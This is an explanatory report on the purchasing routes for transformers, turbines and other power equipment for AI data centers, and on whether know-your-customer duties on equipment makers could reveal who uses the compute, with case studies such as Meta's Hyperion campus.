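# Who buys power equipment for AI data centers, and can know-your-customer duties reveal who uses the compute?

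## What is a buyer of record, and who counts as the end user?

Data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models need heavy electrical and mechanical equipment: transformers, switchgear, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling plant. The company that orders this equipment is often not the one that will use the computing power. For example, a utility may buy the transformer and a construction firm may buy the switchgear, with the AI company named on neither order. The *buyer of record* is the legal entity named as purchaser in an order or contract. The *compute end user* is the organisation that runs AI workloads on the data center's chips, regardless of who owns the building or its power plant.

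Governments that want to regulate AI have an interest in knowing who the compute end user is, and equipment makers might seem well placed to help, since every large site needs their products. A government could ask them for information or put them under a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, like the one banks have. A KYC duty legally requires a seller to establish who its customer is and, in some regimes, what the goods or services are for. How well either approach works depends on how far removed the buyer of record is from the compute end user, and on whether the seller has to identify the party behind its immediate customer (look-through).

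Suppose a utility buys a large transformer for a new substation that will feed a campus of data centers. A property developer owns the campus and has leased it to an AI company for twenty years. This order is invented, but such leases exist. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports a 20-year lease between TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, and the AI company Anthropic. The transformer manufacturer's sales staff would probably name the utility as the end user, because it will install the unit and own it for as long as it lasts. They would be right, but their answer would not help an official find out who trains AI models on the campus.

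### The equipment and the parties

According to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a broad survey of the data center industry, power usually arrives on a line from the nearest high-voltage connection, passes through large transformers that lower the voltage to a usable level, and then goes through batteries and distribution units to the servers. Switchgear is the set of breakers and switches that connects circuits and disconnects them during a fault. A gas turbine burns gas to drive a generator. Some sites install their own turbines as behind-the-meter power, which supplies the site directly from the customer's side of the utility meter. Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the grid fails. Chillers work much like household refrigerators and remove the heat from the chips.

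The manufacturer may sell to a utility, which owns the lines and substations up to the customer's meter. On the customer's side of the meter, a developer secures land, power and permits for a site and has it built. Developers often act through a special-purpose company, created for one project, whose name may not reveal who is behind it. An engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor may design the plant, buy its equipment and build it under one contract. Once the site is built, an operator runs it and a tenant leases the building or its computing capacity. The tenant may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. It may also be a smaller firm that rents its chips to an AI developer, which owns neither the chips nor the building.

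Beacon Point, a one-gigawatt campus in Nueces County, Texas, has most of these parties. Its developer, Hut 8, is a cryptocurrency miner that has moved into data centers and has an interconnection agreement for 1,000 megawatts (MW) with the utility AEP Texas (Hut 8, 2026). King & Spalding, the law firm that represented Hut 8, describes a multi-billion-dollar construction agreement with the engineering firm Jacobs, which is working with Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment. The buyer named on a factory's order for this project could plausibly have been Hut 8, AEP Texas, Jacobs or Vertiv.

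It would not have found the tenant's name. Hut 8 declined to name the tenant when it announced the first lease in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center*, 2026). The tenant doubled its capacity to 704 MW in July and was still anonymous, Quartz (2026) reported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 MW. At that rate, 704 MW would run more than half a million of them.

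Confidential tenants are standard in large leases of this type, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease*. On 1 December 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced another lease, for 18 years and $7.2 billion. In the headline, it identified the tenant only as "a Developer of Frontier AI Models" and described the project as its first in-house build-out. If that means Hut 8 will do work that Jacobs did at Beacon Point, equipment makers will see a different buyer of record for a similar kind of building.

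### Five meanings of "end user"

In the transformer example, the AI company leased the campus itself. Suppose instead that a cloud company leases the campus and rents chips to the AI company, and that the developer has hired a specialist firm to run the site. "End user" can then mean any of five companies.

| Meaning of "end user" | What that party does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User of the equipment | Installs the transformer and keeps it in service | The utility |
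| Buyer of the electricity | Holds the power account for the site | The developer's special-purpose company |
| Operator | Runs the data center day to day | The specialist firm |
| Tenant | Leases the building or its capacity | The cloud company |
| Compute end user | Runs AI workloads on the chips | The AI company |

All five answers are true, and nobody in the example has hidden anything. People filling in an "end user" box on a form tend to give the answer that fits their own trade. Statutes add to the confusion because each defines the term for its own purposes.

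The number of parties involved depends on who owns the building and the hardware, and Pilz and Heim distinguish four ownership models. In the first, a company runs its own hardware in its own building and uses the computing power itself, so the operator and the compute end user are the same firm. In the second, a company owns the building and hardware but rents out the computing power, as a cloud provider does. In the third, a colocation provider owns the building and its power and cooling systems, and customers install their own hardware for their own use. In the fourth, the colocation customer is itself a cloud provider, so the building, the hardware and the workload belong to three different parties. Pilz and Heim add that cloud customers usually do not know where the hardware is. An AI company may therefore not know which substation feeds its chips, just as the transformer maker may not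 know which AI company uses them. This is less likely where one customer takes a whole campus.

Their impression in 2023 was that the owners of large AI clusters mostly also owned the data centers that housed them. The Kentucky and Texas leases follow a different pattern that involves more parties.

Even a single heading in the table can be hard to fill in for a real site. At Beacon Point, Hut 8 signed the interconnection agreement, but that does not show who buys the power. The agreement covers delivery, and in much of Texas one company delivers electricity while another sells it. The lease is also "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays the operating expenses on top of the rent. The trade publisher IREI reports that the tenant will install its own computing equipment to support AI training and inference (running a finished model). The tenant would therefore own the hardware, but the models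 could be its own or its customers'.

The compute end user can be further away still. *Transparency*, the AI Now Institute's guide for governments deciding on data center projects, gives the example of an Amazon data center that hosts Amazon's cloud business. That business sells services to the software company Palantir, which has a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. The institute suggests that Palantir could be considered an end user of the building. If Palantir runs AI workloads there, it is the compute end user, and the agency is a customer for the results. Someone interested in the effects of surveillance might also want to name the agency.

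The AI Now Institute notes that some developers apply for permits before they have any tenant, so a developer that orders equipment at that stage cannot name the compute end user. A transformer can also stay in service for decades, longer than the 15-year base term at Beacon Point, so an end user identified correctly at the time of the order may change when a new tenant moves in.

### Why governments would want the compute end user

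A rule requiring developers to test large models for dangerous capabilities before release, for instance, can bind only whoever trains or releases the model, so the utility and the landlord have nothing to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, bases its scheme for checking such rules on declarations. Organisations that own or use computing power on a large scale, which the paper defines as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, would declare what they own and what they do with it. A verifier would then check that the declared activity took place as described and complied with the rules, and that no undeclared activity took place in known or hidden data centers.

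For a known data center, the verifier needs to identify the compute end user, both because that party has the models, data and code to declare and because the verifier needs a name to assign blame. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that a violation may be the fault of the cloud provider or of its customer, and they suggest reporting requirements as a way to tell which. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) notes that a regulator who knows where chips are and who owns them still knows only so much about how they are used. The regulator would learn even less from the location and owner of a transformer, which is much further removed from that use.

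A verifier looking for a hidden data center needs a delivery address from the supplier more than a buyer's name. If a delivery note leads inspectors to an undeclared building full of AI chips, they can find out there who uses the chips, so it hardly matters that the order was in a contractor's name.

Hidden sites are also where the existing proposals are weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for checking international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to become unmanageable as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100s. Below that size the cooling equipment starts to look like what stands on the roof of a hospital or a supermarket. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7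 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but whose catalogue of data centers covers sites with only 15% of the chips. (The catalogue was only ever aimed at large and visible sites.)

It is not clear that orders for heavy power equipment would fill this gap. Large substation transformers and gas turbines are used at sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts, which satellites can already find once they exist. An order might give earlier warning, since the buyer places it before the building is up. It might also provide a name, but buying through an intermediary changes which name appears.

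### What researchers have proposed to ask of suppliers

In a two-sentence proposal, Baker and colleagues suggest that data center suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, and note that data centers contain many specialised components besides AI chips. The proposal cites only Pilz and Heim. It does not specify which suppliers or documents it covers, or whether disclosure would be voluntary. It also does not mention intermediaries or explain what a verifier should do when a document lists a utility or contractor as the customer.

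It would be unfair to rely heavily on these two sentences, which come from a list of supplementary mechanisms that Baker and colleagues consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. Their main argument rests on monitoring chips and on people such as whistleblowers. They still see a reason to keep weak mechanisms, because evading one may expose the violator to a stronger one. For example, a state that hides a data center under water has to hire one of the few companies able to build it, whose staff may talk. Elsewhere, they count supplier staff among the potential whistleblowers. By the same reasoning, a buyer who adds intermediaries to disguise an order also adds people who could reveal it, but only if those people know what the equipment is for.

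The citation supports the proposal less than it seems to. Pilz and Heim write that construction requires a range of specialised inputs, often with long waiting times, but they add in the next sentence that few components are highly specialised and that the difficulty lies in the number of them. If a factory or a hospital could have ordered the same chiller, a record of the sale reveals little beyond what can be learned from the buyer and the address.

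Other papers come close to this idea but don't take it up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching customs records and large payments for signs of unauthorised data centers, but it focuses mainly on AI chips and other specialised hardware. Its table of evasion techniques includes intermediaries in the form of shell corporations. Companies that stand between the maker and the user are normal in the power equipment trade, so a verifier who treated each one as a warning sign would have far too many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for sites with anomalously high power use and sending inspectors, without involving suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues. Their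 comparison lists satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers and several other detection methods, but has no separate row for suppliers of power and cooling equipment.

### Where know-your-customer duties stand

A bank under a KYC duty has to identify the person or company that opens an account. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also has to find out who owns or controls it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that sell access to AI chips. One advantage is that the provider already knows from the order how much computing power a customer wants, without looking at anybody's code or data. It is harder to find out what the customer will use it for. Providers can collect statements about planned use, but Egan and Heim concede that these are difficult to verify, and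 some providers sell "confidential" computing designed so that they cannot see what the customer is doing.

In the simple case, a cloud provider deals directly with the compute end user. The transformer maker in the example, however, sells to a utility, and the AI company is several contracts away. A duty that stopped at the immediate customer would be easy to meet because the maker would only have to record the name of the utility, which it already knows.

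Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include KYC, both for compute providers. It remains unclear whether any jurisdiction already imposes a KYC duty on sellers of heavy electrical equipment for AI sites. The comparison cannot rule out such a national law because it covers proposals for international agreements and leaves legal matters aside.

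## Who buys the heavy electrical equipment for AI data centers?

Data centers get power equipment through at least six purchasing routes, and the route determines whose name the manufacturer records. One campus may use several routes at once. For example, the utility might buy the transformer at the end of its line, while a contractor buys the switchgear and a separate power company brings in its own gas turbines. In the table, "owner" means whoever owns the project under construction, whether a hyperscaler, a developer or a utility.

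| Route | Who signs the order | Who pays | Who takes title | Whom the manufacturer deals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility purchase | The utility | The utility, which recovers the cost from its customers | The utility, which keeps the equipment | The utility's buyers and engineers |
| Turnkey EPC contract | The EPC contractor | The contractor, out of the price the owner pays for the whole plant | Usually the contractor, then the owner | Mainly the contractor |
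| Construction management | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner and the construction manager |
| Owner-furnished equipment | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner, and the installing contractor on delivery |
| Developer purchase | The developer or its special-purpose company | The developer, which recovers the cost through rent or a sale | The developer's company | The developer |
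| Purchase by an on-site power seller | The power seller | The power seller, which recovers the cost through a power contract | The power seller | The power seller |

Each contract fixes its own moment for title to pass, such as payment, shipment or arrival at the site.

### How the routes work

When a utility buys the transformer, the data center pays for it through its electricity bills, which can closely track the cost of the equipment. The chief financial officer of Southern Company, a large US utility group, said its new data center contracts include minimum bills that "cover all of our costs, whether or not the meter spins", according to Power Magazine's *Ready, Go, Set*. A hyperscaler can therefore fund a turbine under a contract that doesn't include the turbine maker.

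Under a turnkey contract, the EPC contractor hands over a working plant and bears the risk that prices rise or deliveries are late. Many contractors no longer want that risk. Bechtel still accepts fixed prices, but KBR left the fixed-price market in 2022, and the head of McDermott said his industry could no longer afford to bid for such work at a single price. Jacobs, the engineering firm on the Beacon Point campus, told investors in May 2025 that about 70% of its work was cost-reimbursable, meaning the client pays the actual costs.

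Under a reimbursable contract, the contractor can still order a transformer in its own name and bill the owner for it. But the owner bears the price risk either way, so it has less reason to leave the buying to the contractor.

Owners have two common ways to buy the equipment themselves. One is construction management, which *Five Critical Decisions for Data Center Power Projects* (Kolton, 2026) describes for sites that generate their own power. A contractor coordinates design, purchasing and construction, while the owner holds the main contracts with the key vendors. The owner gains control and flexibility but takes on more of the risk that one vendor's equipment won't work with another's.

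The other way, owner-furnished equipment, covers only selected items. Traditionally the contractor or its subcontractors supply the generators, switchgear, cooling plant and uninterruptible power supplies (the batteries that bridge a power cut). With owner-furnished equipment, the owner chooses the manufacturer, negotiates the price, awards the contract and oversees production, often while the building is still being designed. The contractor then installs and tests the equipment. Ramnauth (2026), in *What is owner-furnished contractor-installed procurement?*, gives several reasons to buy this way. Manufacturing can start before construction, the owner avoids layers of subcontractor mark-up, and a company with many sites can buy the same generator in bulk for all of them. But the owner has to run the purchasing and bears more of the loss if a delivery is late.

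Ramnauth, a cost manager who works on hyperscale projects, considers the method particularly well suited to data centers but gives no figure for how many use it. Even if they all did, this would remove only the contractor from the chain between the manufacturer and the end user of the compute. When a hyperscaler builds for itself, the order would be in its own name. When a developer builds to lease, the order would be in the name of the developer or its special-purpose company, and would still not name the tenant.

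Manufacturers have long worked with data center developers. Caterpillar, which makes engines, generators and small turbines, has done so since the 1990s, according to Good (2026). Some developers now design the power supply along with the buildings. For example, Crusoe, which builds AI campuses, combines gas, batteries and renewable power to suit each customer.

At other sites, a specialist company generates the power. Frontier Infrastructure, which is backed by the investment firm Tailwater Capital, bought 16 small gas turbines from Baker Hughes in May 2025 to power data center projects in Texas and Wyoming. Frontier is the buyer of record for the turbines, and the data center buys power from Frontier. If a tenant leases the building and rents out its chips, the lease and the chip rental are two more contracts between Frontier and the AI company. VoltaGrid, which works with the oilfield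 services company Halliburton, and Scale Microgrid Solutions also supply on-site power.

Oilfield services companies already run small turbines and gas engines at drilling sites, and a Barclays analyst told Good that they can move those machines across Texas to data center developers. So a turbine ordered for a drilling site in the Permian Basin could be powering AI chips a few years later. The manufacturer's sales record would be accurate but would not show the data center.

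### Buying before there is a project

Long delivery times force buyers to order some equipment while much about the project is still undecided. Power Magazine reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in October 2025, and that the engineering firm Black & Veatch found a data center takes about 18 months, or 78 weeks, from the final investment decision to operation. At those averages, the buyer has to order the transformer nearly a year before the final investment decision. Switchgear takes 44 weeks, so the buyer can order it after that decision, when they are more likely to know the tenant.

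Turbines take even longer to get. In April 2026, the lead time was about three years at GE Vernova, the former General Electric business that makes gas turbines and grid equipment. Its customers therefore start by paying to reserve future factory capacity, which is called a slot reservation. A manager at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell told Power Magazine that owners now put down deposits "often before permits are secured, or the project is even fully defined".

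On its July 2026 earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) said it counts a reservation as an order only once the customer has a firm path to meeting its schedule, including a gas pipeline and an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, has said that some customers pay so much upfront that the company could arguably book their reservations as orders. At the end of June, GE Vernova had 63 gigawatts (GW) of reservations and 53 GW of firm orders.

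Most new turbine business now begins as a reservation. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reported that 10 GW of reservations became firm orders during the second quarter, yet total reservations still grew from 56 to 63 GW. New reservations must have come to about 17 GW, out of roughly 20 GW that GE Vernova signed in the quarter. An official who asked only for the names behind firm orders would miss more than half of the capacity under contract. Asking for reservations too would provide names earlier, but some of those customers would not yet have a builder or a fuel supply, let alone a tenant.

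A framework agreement sets terms and expected volumes for several years, and the customer places individual orders under it as needed. Hitachi Energy, a large transformer maker, has sold much of its future output through such agreements and through capacity reservations. Its chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, said in Toyo Keizai's *Nobody Saw It Coming* (2026) that customers had already contracted for the capacity the company was adding and in many cases had paid in advance. A customer without a reservation may wait two to four years. When Schierenbeck ran a German utility, a transformer arrived eight months after he submitted the specification.

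This scarcity favours large repeat buyers such as hyperscalers, which can reserve capacity in their own names. A smaller developer may find it quicker to buy through a utility, contractor or power seller that already has a place in the queue. That would add an intermediary for ordinary commercial reasons.

At its December 2025 investor meeting, GE Vernova (2025) described two versions of the framework idea. It had signed agreements with its largest US utility customers for grid equipment, which did not yet count as orders. It was also asking hyperscalers to commit to a minimum volume of gas turbines for 2031 to 2035. The hyperscalers could then "syndicate where it goes and who builds and operates it in the end", Strazik said. Under such a deal, the manufacturer would know the hyperscaler years in advance but not the site, builder or operator, and another company might eventually own the power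 plant. GE Vernova had not closed any of these turbine agreements by April 2026, although hyperscalers were still signing individual contracts for 2030.

Utilities also buy in bulk. Entergy, which serves the US Gulf Coast, has secured more than 19 GW of generation components, according to Power Magazine. They include 4.5 GW of turbines and related equipment for 2031 and 2032. It has also secured 90% of the materials for its transmission projects through 2030. American Electric Power, the parent of the utility at Beacon Point, has secured 8.7 GW of gas turbines. It expects 28 GW of new load under contract, mostly from hyperscalers that must pay whether or not they use the power.

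These utilities know many of their large customers by name; Entergy's executives mention Google and Meta. But a utility buys the components for a programme of power plants and lines, and a plant that feeds the grid serves every customer on the network. When Entergy orders a turbine for 2031, the turbine may not yet be meant for any particular data center. If the utility and the manufacturer then had to name the end user of each unit, even honest answers would be blanks or guesses.

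### How often do data center companies buy directly?

In 2024, it was roughly true that data center operators rarely bought gas turbines. GE Vernova's CEO, Strazik, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that "Big Tech" could make up 25% of the company's customer base that year, up from 10% in 2025 and a "negligible" share in 2024, according to a summary in Energy Central's *AI Boom Shifts the Mix of GE Vernova’s Customers, CEO Says*.

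Later figures are harder to compare than they look, because companies and reporters use three descriptions almost interchangeably. A turbine may be ordered *by* a hyperscaler, ordered *for* data centers, as Frontier's were, or *driven* at least in part by data center demand, as when Entergy buys one because its load forecast has gone up. The hyperscaler is the manufacturer's named customer only in the first case.

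GE Vernova has described its data center business in different ways. In December 2025 it said that hyperscalers accounted for only 10% of its gas turbine backlog and that it expected about a third in future. In April 2026, GE Vernova (2026) told investors that 20% of its 100 GW under contract was "explicitly supporting data centers", but later in the same call Strazik described that 20% as "direct to the data centers". If Frontier's turbines had come from GE Vernova, only the "supporting" description would fit them.

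By July the total had grown to 116 GW with about 100 customers, and the company again gave 20% as the share "for data centers". The share was still 20% in the third quarter. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report that relays the trade outlet Datacenter Dynamics, gives about 100 buyers of gas equipment, 20% of them data center operators. Taken literally, that would be about 20 companies, which is more than the number of hyperscalers, so the category probably includes developers or power sellers.

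The published share has stayed at about a fifth since April, below the 25% that Strazik suggested in January and the one-third he expected in December. These figures show that direct buying is not negligible, but they can't establish that it has levelled off, because they are rounded and have different bases, and December's 10% left out slot reservations.

The change has been faster in grid equipment. GE Vernova's Electrification division sells transformers, switchgear and complete substations, and the table shows its data center orders over time.

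| Period | Data center orders | All Electrification orders | Description of the customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.6 billion | – | Hyperscale data centers | Utility Dive |
| January to September 2025 | $0.9 billion | – | Hyperscale data centers | Utility Dive |
| First quarter of 2026 | $2.4 billion | $7.1 billion | Data centers | GE Vernova |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.7 billion | $6.3 billion | Data centers | GE Vernova |

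Data center orders in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded those for all of 2025. In the first half of 2026, data centers accounted for well over a third of the division's orders, about twice their share of gas turbine orders. *AI juices business for GE spinoff* (Storrow, 2025) described the 2025 orders as direct sales to technology firms. The broader label used in 2026 may also include developers, in which case part of the increase since 2024 comes from counting more kinds of customer, though this is unlikely to explain most of it, given its size.

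GE Vernova said that most of its data center orders in the first quarter were for substation equipment, which stands outside the building. On a large campus, the developer or hyperscaler may own a substation on its side of the meter and then needs its own large transformer, though utilities are usually assumed to buy such equipment. Data centers' share of sales also rose from 10% in 2024 to nearly 20% in 2025 at Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova has since bought outright.

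Hyperscalers work even more closely with manufacturers on newer products. One is sharing the cost of developing GE Vernova's solid-state transformer, which uses power electronics to do the work of a conventional transformer, and has committed to buying 1,000 if the design meets its specification. ServerNews reports that in the third quarter of 2026, an unnamed hyperscaler signed GE Vernova's first agreement for a medium-voltage backup power system, and another ordered a solid-state transformer for outdoor use. A manufacturer almost certainly knows who its customer is when the two design the equipment together.

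In May 2026, Christian Bruch, chief executive of GE Vernova's German rival Siemens Energy, said the company aimed to keep its exposure to data center demand at about a quarter in gas turbines and below 10% in grid equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026). He said that data center operators and Middle Eastern customers together accounted for about half of gas turbine orders in the quarter to June, as Steitz and Käckenhoff reported in *AI data centres, Middle East demand drive record quarter at Siemens Energy*. That figure doesn't show how much came from each group. "Exposure" may also include turbines that a utility buys to serve data centers. In grid equipment, data centers account for more than a third of GE Vernova's orders, while Siemens Energy aims to keep its exposure below a tenth, which is a reason not to treat either company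 as typical of the trade.

Reports of what data centers have "driven" give much larger numbers. E&E News reported, under the headline *Data centers drive gas demand*, that turbine orders at GE Vernova's power division had risen from $7.1 billion to $16.7 billion in a year, but the latter figure covers the whole division, including maintenance and nuclear work. S&P Global (2026) cited a forecast that orders "tied to data-center electrification" would grow 29% to $24.8 billion in 2026. That implies about $19 billion for 2025, when the company itself counted less than $2.4 billion in data center orders in its Electrification division. The forecast apparently covers everything that division sells, so reading it as a measure of direct purchases would make the problem of intermediaries seem to have almost disappeared.

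The company's 20% for turbines, by contrast, is too low as an estimate of the share that will power data centers. The other 80% belongs to "traditional" customers, chiefly utilities and independent power producers, and some of them are buying because of data centers. In April's figures, traditional customers held about 80 GW of contracts and data centers about 20 GW. If a quarter of the traditional customers' capacity served data centers, that would add another 20 GW, as much as data centers contracted for directly. The actual proportion is unknown, and many of these customers are in countries with little AI construction. But American Electric Power's 28 GW of committed load suggests that the proportion could be well above a quarter for some US utilities.

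### Where the buyer's name helps and where it does not

None of these manufacturers breaks its orders down by both equipment and type of buyer, so the entries below are judgements based on the purchasing routes and company figures.

| Equipment | Usual buyer of record | Other buyers | Gap between buyer and compute end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid transformers and large turbines | Utility or independent power producer | Hyperscaler or developer, for a substation or power plant of its own | Large, and often impossible to close at the time of order |
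| On-site turbines and engines | On-site power seller or developer | Hyperscaler; utility | Large where the seller owns the machines and can move them |
| Switchgear | Contractor inside the site; utility on its own network | Owner, as owner-furnished equipment | Shrinking where a hyperscaler is the owner |
| Backup generators | Contractor or owner | Developer that buys for several sites | Shrinking where a hyperscaler is the owner |
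| Chillers | Contractor or its cooling subcontractor | Owner, as owner-furnished equipment | Shrinking where a hyperscaler is the owner |

The gap is widest for equipment that utilities buy in bulk. It would remain wide under a stricter duty on the manufacturer, because the utility may not have assigned the equipment to a customer yet. Sellers of on-site power are an easier case. Frontier had data center projects in mind when it bought its turbines, so a supplier that asked could have received a useful answer. The supplier would need to ask again if the turbines moved.

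Whether a developer can name its tenant when it buys equipment depends largely on how early it orders. A developer that reserves a turbine for 2030 may not have a tenant yet, whereas one that orders switchgear 44 weeks before it needs it may have already signed the lease. The switchgear order, though smaller and later, could therefore be more informative, but switchgear is also far more common in ordinary buildings.

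Direct buying has most narrowed the gap between who buys the equipment and who uses the compute at hyperscalers, which have the money to reserve factory capacity and enough sites to justify buying generators in bulk. But an AI company that rents chips from a hyperscaler does not appear on these orders.

Hyperscalers would also be the easiest companies for a government to find by other means, because they are few and most are publicly listed. A less familiar AI company that leases a building from a developer and gets its power from a separate seller is harder to trace. The growth in hyperscalers' direct purchases doesn't make that company's name any more likely to appear on an equipment order.

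## How do real projects separate the equipment buyer from the compute user?

Meta could afford to buy gas turbines for Hyperion, the AI campus it is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but it left the power plants to the local utility. The customer on the electricity contract is a little-known company, Laidley LLC. A manufacturer could therefore have sold a turbine for the project and completed the order accurately without naming Meta.

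Hyperion has an unusually long public record because the utility, Entergy Louisiana, needed approval from the state's Public Service Commission to build the plants. The records for the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, and for a proposed data center in Piqua, Ohio, are much thinner, and reporters inferred some of the links between the equipment buyer and the compute user. Manufacturers don't usually publish their order files, so the files' contents also have to be inferred, based on who signed the other contracts.

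### Hyperion up to the regulator's vote

Laidley became a Delaware company on 15 March 2024, according to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), which was filed on behalf of two groups critical of the project. Power Magazine reported that Laidley approached officials in Richland Parish in July. On 30 October, Entergy asked the commission to approve three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, a high-voltage line and new substations, all to serve a single customer. The customer's name was not yet public, and Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* describes hundreds of pages of redacted documents about it.

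*Meta goes all in on gas to power a mega data center* (Tomich, 2024) named Meta on 21 November, within about three weeks of the application. Meta announced the campus in December, according to Fortune (2025).

Entergy was already preparing to buy equipment in that period. Its chief executive, Phillip May, testified that the company had to begin engineering work and start buying items with long delivery times in 2024 to meet the customer's schedule, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. Some manufacturers may therefore have received their first enquiries, or even orders, before the public knew who the customer was.

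The order file for a turbine or a substation transformer would have named Entergy Louisiana or a contractor working for it. It is less clear which of the two placed the orders, or who made the turbines. According to Entergy, the turbine maker Mitsubishi Power worked on an earlier plant in Texas with two engineering firms in the consortium that had the construction contract. If the Louisiana plants followed that pattern, the manufacturer would have known which plant its turbines were for and that Entergy would own them.

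The manufacturer may have known even less when it first committed the machines. MarketBeat's *Entergy Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that Entergy had signed an exclusivity agreement for the main equipment of future power plants, including 15 combined-cycle turbines. Entergy signed it before the commission voted on the three plants for Meta. If the turbines for those plants came from that agreement, the manufacturer's first record of them might have included the utility's name and a quantity but no plant.

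The delivery address would have been more useful. Entergy planned to put about 1,500 MW, or two-thirds of the new capacity, at the data center site in Holly Ridge. From late November 2024, a supplier shipping to Holly Ridge could have identified the compute end user from a newspaper. The address of the remaining plant would have revealed less, because that plant would have looked like any other addition to Entergy's grid.

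Entergy, the manufacturer's immediate customer, knew from the beginning that Meta was the compute end user. Larry Hand, who spoke for the utility at the Louisiana Public Service Commission's August 2025 meeting, recalled that the talks started when Meta was looking at other southern states and Louisiana was not on its list (*LPSC B&E Open Session*, 2025). Entergy could therefore have named Meta at any point if it had been free to do so.

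Laidley would have been a much less useful party to ask. In March 2025 the two groups that Miller represents asked the commission to make Laidley and Meta parties to the case. They doubted that Laidley, a new company that had never run a data center, could supply the information they wanted. Entergy had already referred some of their questions to Meta rather than to Laidley. The judge refused in April, reasoning that the commission could decide Entergy's application without either company. A rule that required only the name on the electricity contract would have identified a real company that could provide little information about the project.

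By August 2025, the case documents clearly showed the connection. Entergy Louisiana (2025) attributed the investment to Meta "through its subsidiary Laidley LLC," which it called "Customer," and this description remained accurate for about two months.

### Hyperion after the vote

The commission approved the plants on 20 August 2025. Beignet Investor LLC was formed in Delaware the same day. In October, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The venture would develop and own the campus, with the Blue Owl funds holding 80% and Meta 20%. Meta would manage the construction and the property, and rent all of the buildings once they were complete.

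| Role | At the vote in August 2025 | After the deal in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the gas plants | Entergy Louisiana | Entergy Louisiana |
| Customer on the electricity contract | Laidley | Laidley |
| Owner of the campus | Meta, through Laidley | Joint venture: Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Manager of construction and property | Presumably Meta | Meta |
| Tenant | None, since Meta owned the campus | Meta, on leases with a four-year initial term |
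| Compute end user | Meta | Meta |

Beignet's exact place in this structure is uncertain because Miller's filing calls it the joint venture in one passage and the holder of the 80% stake in another. In both versions, Beignet now owns Laidley, so Laidley is no longer a Meta subsidiary in the ordinary sense.

Before the deal, tracing Laidley's owner and tracing the user of its compute would both have led to Meta. A bank's KYC check traces ownership, so one run on Laidley in August 2025 would have identified Meta. After the deal, it would mainly identify Blue Owl's funds, which finance the campus but do not run AI workloads there. The lease still leads to Meta, but an ownership check wouldn't necessarily include the lease.

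The sale also affected equipment inside the campus. Meta handed over construction in progress along with the land, and the venture's budget of about $27 billion covers long-lived power, cooling and network equipment as well as the buildings. Anyone who had sold chillers or switchgear to Meta, Laidley or a contractor before October would have had a correct record of the buyer and, after the handover, an outdated record of the owner. (The budget description leaves out servers, which suggests that Meta buys its own.)

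Miller argued that Meta had concealed its plans during the case, and asked the commission to investigate. Beignet's registration date fits that account, though it doesn't show what Meta or Entergy knew beforehand. Meta had by then announced the change of ownership in a press release.

The argument that followed in February 2026 was mostly about money, but it shows how Meta's name got into Entergy's files. In the Louisiana Public Service Commission's transcript, *LPSC B&E Open Session* (2026), Hand explains that Laidley is a special-purpose entity without a balance sheet like Meta's. Entergy therefore demanded a guaranty that Meta would pay if Laidley did not. Miller objected that the guaranty covered only construction payments and might not bind Meta now that it no longer owned Laidley. Entergy replied that nothing in the text required Meta to be the owner, and that a further guaranty was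 due before any electricity would flow. The commission's staff sided with Entergy, and the commission declined to investigate, as Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* reported.

Entergy needed to know who was behind Laidley because it was spending billions of dollars on Laidley's behalf. A company that extends credit to a special-purpose company generally has the same incentive. Equipment makers currently have less incentive to find out who is behind an order, because many of their customers pay for factory capacity in advance.

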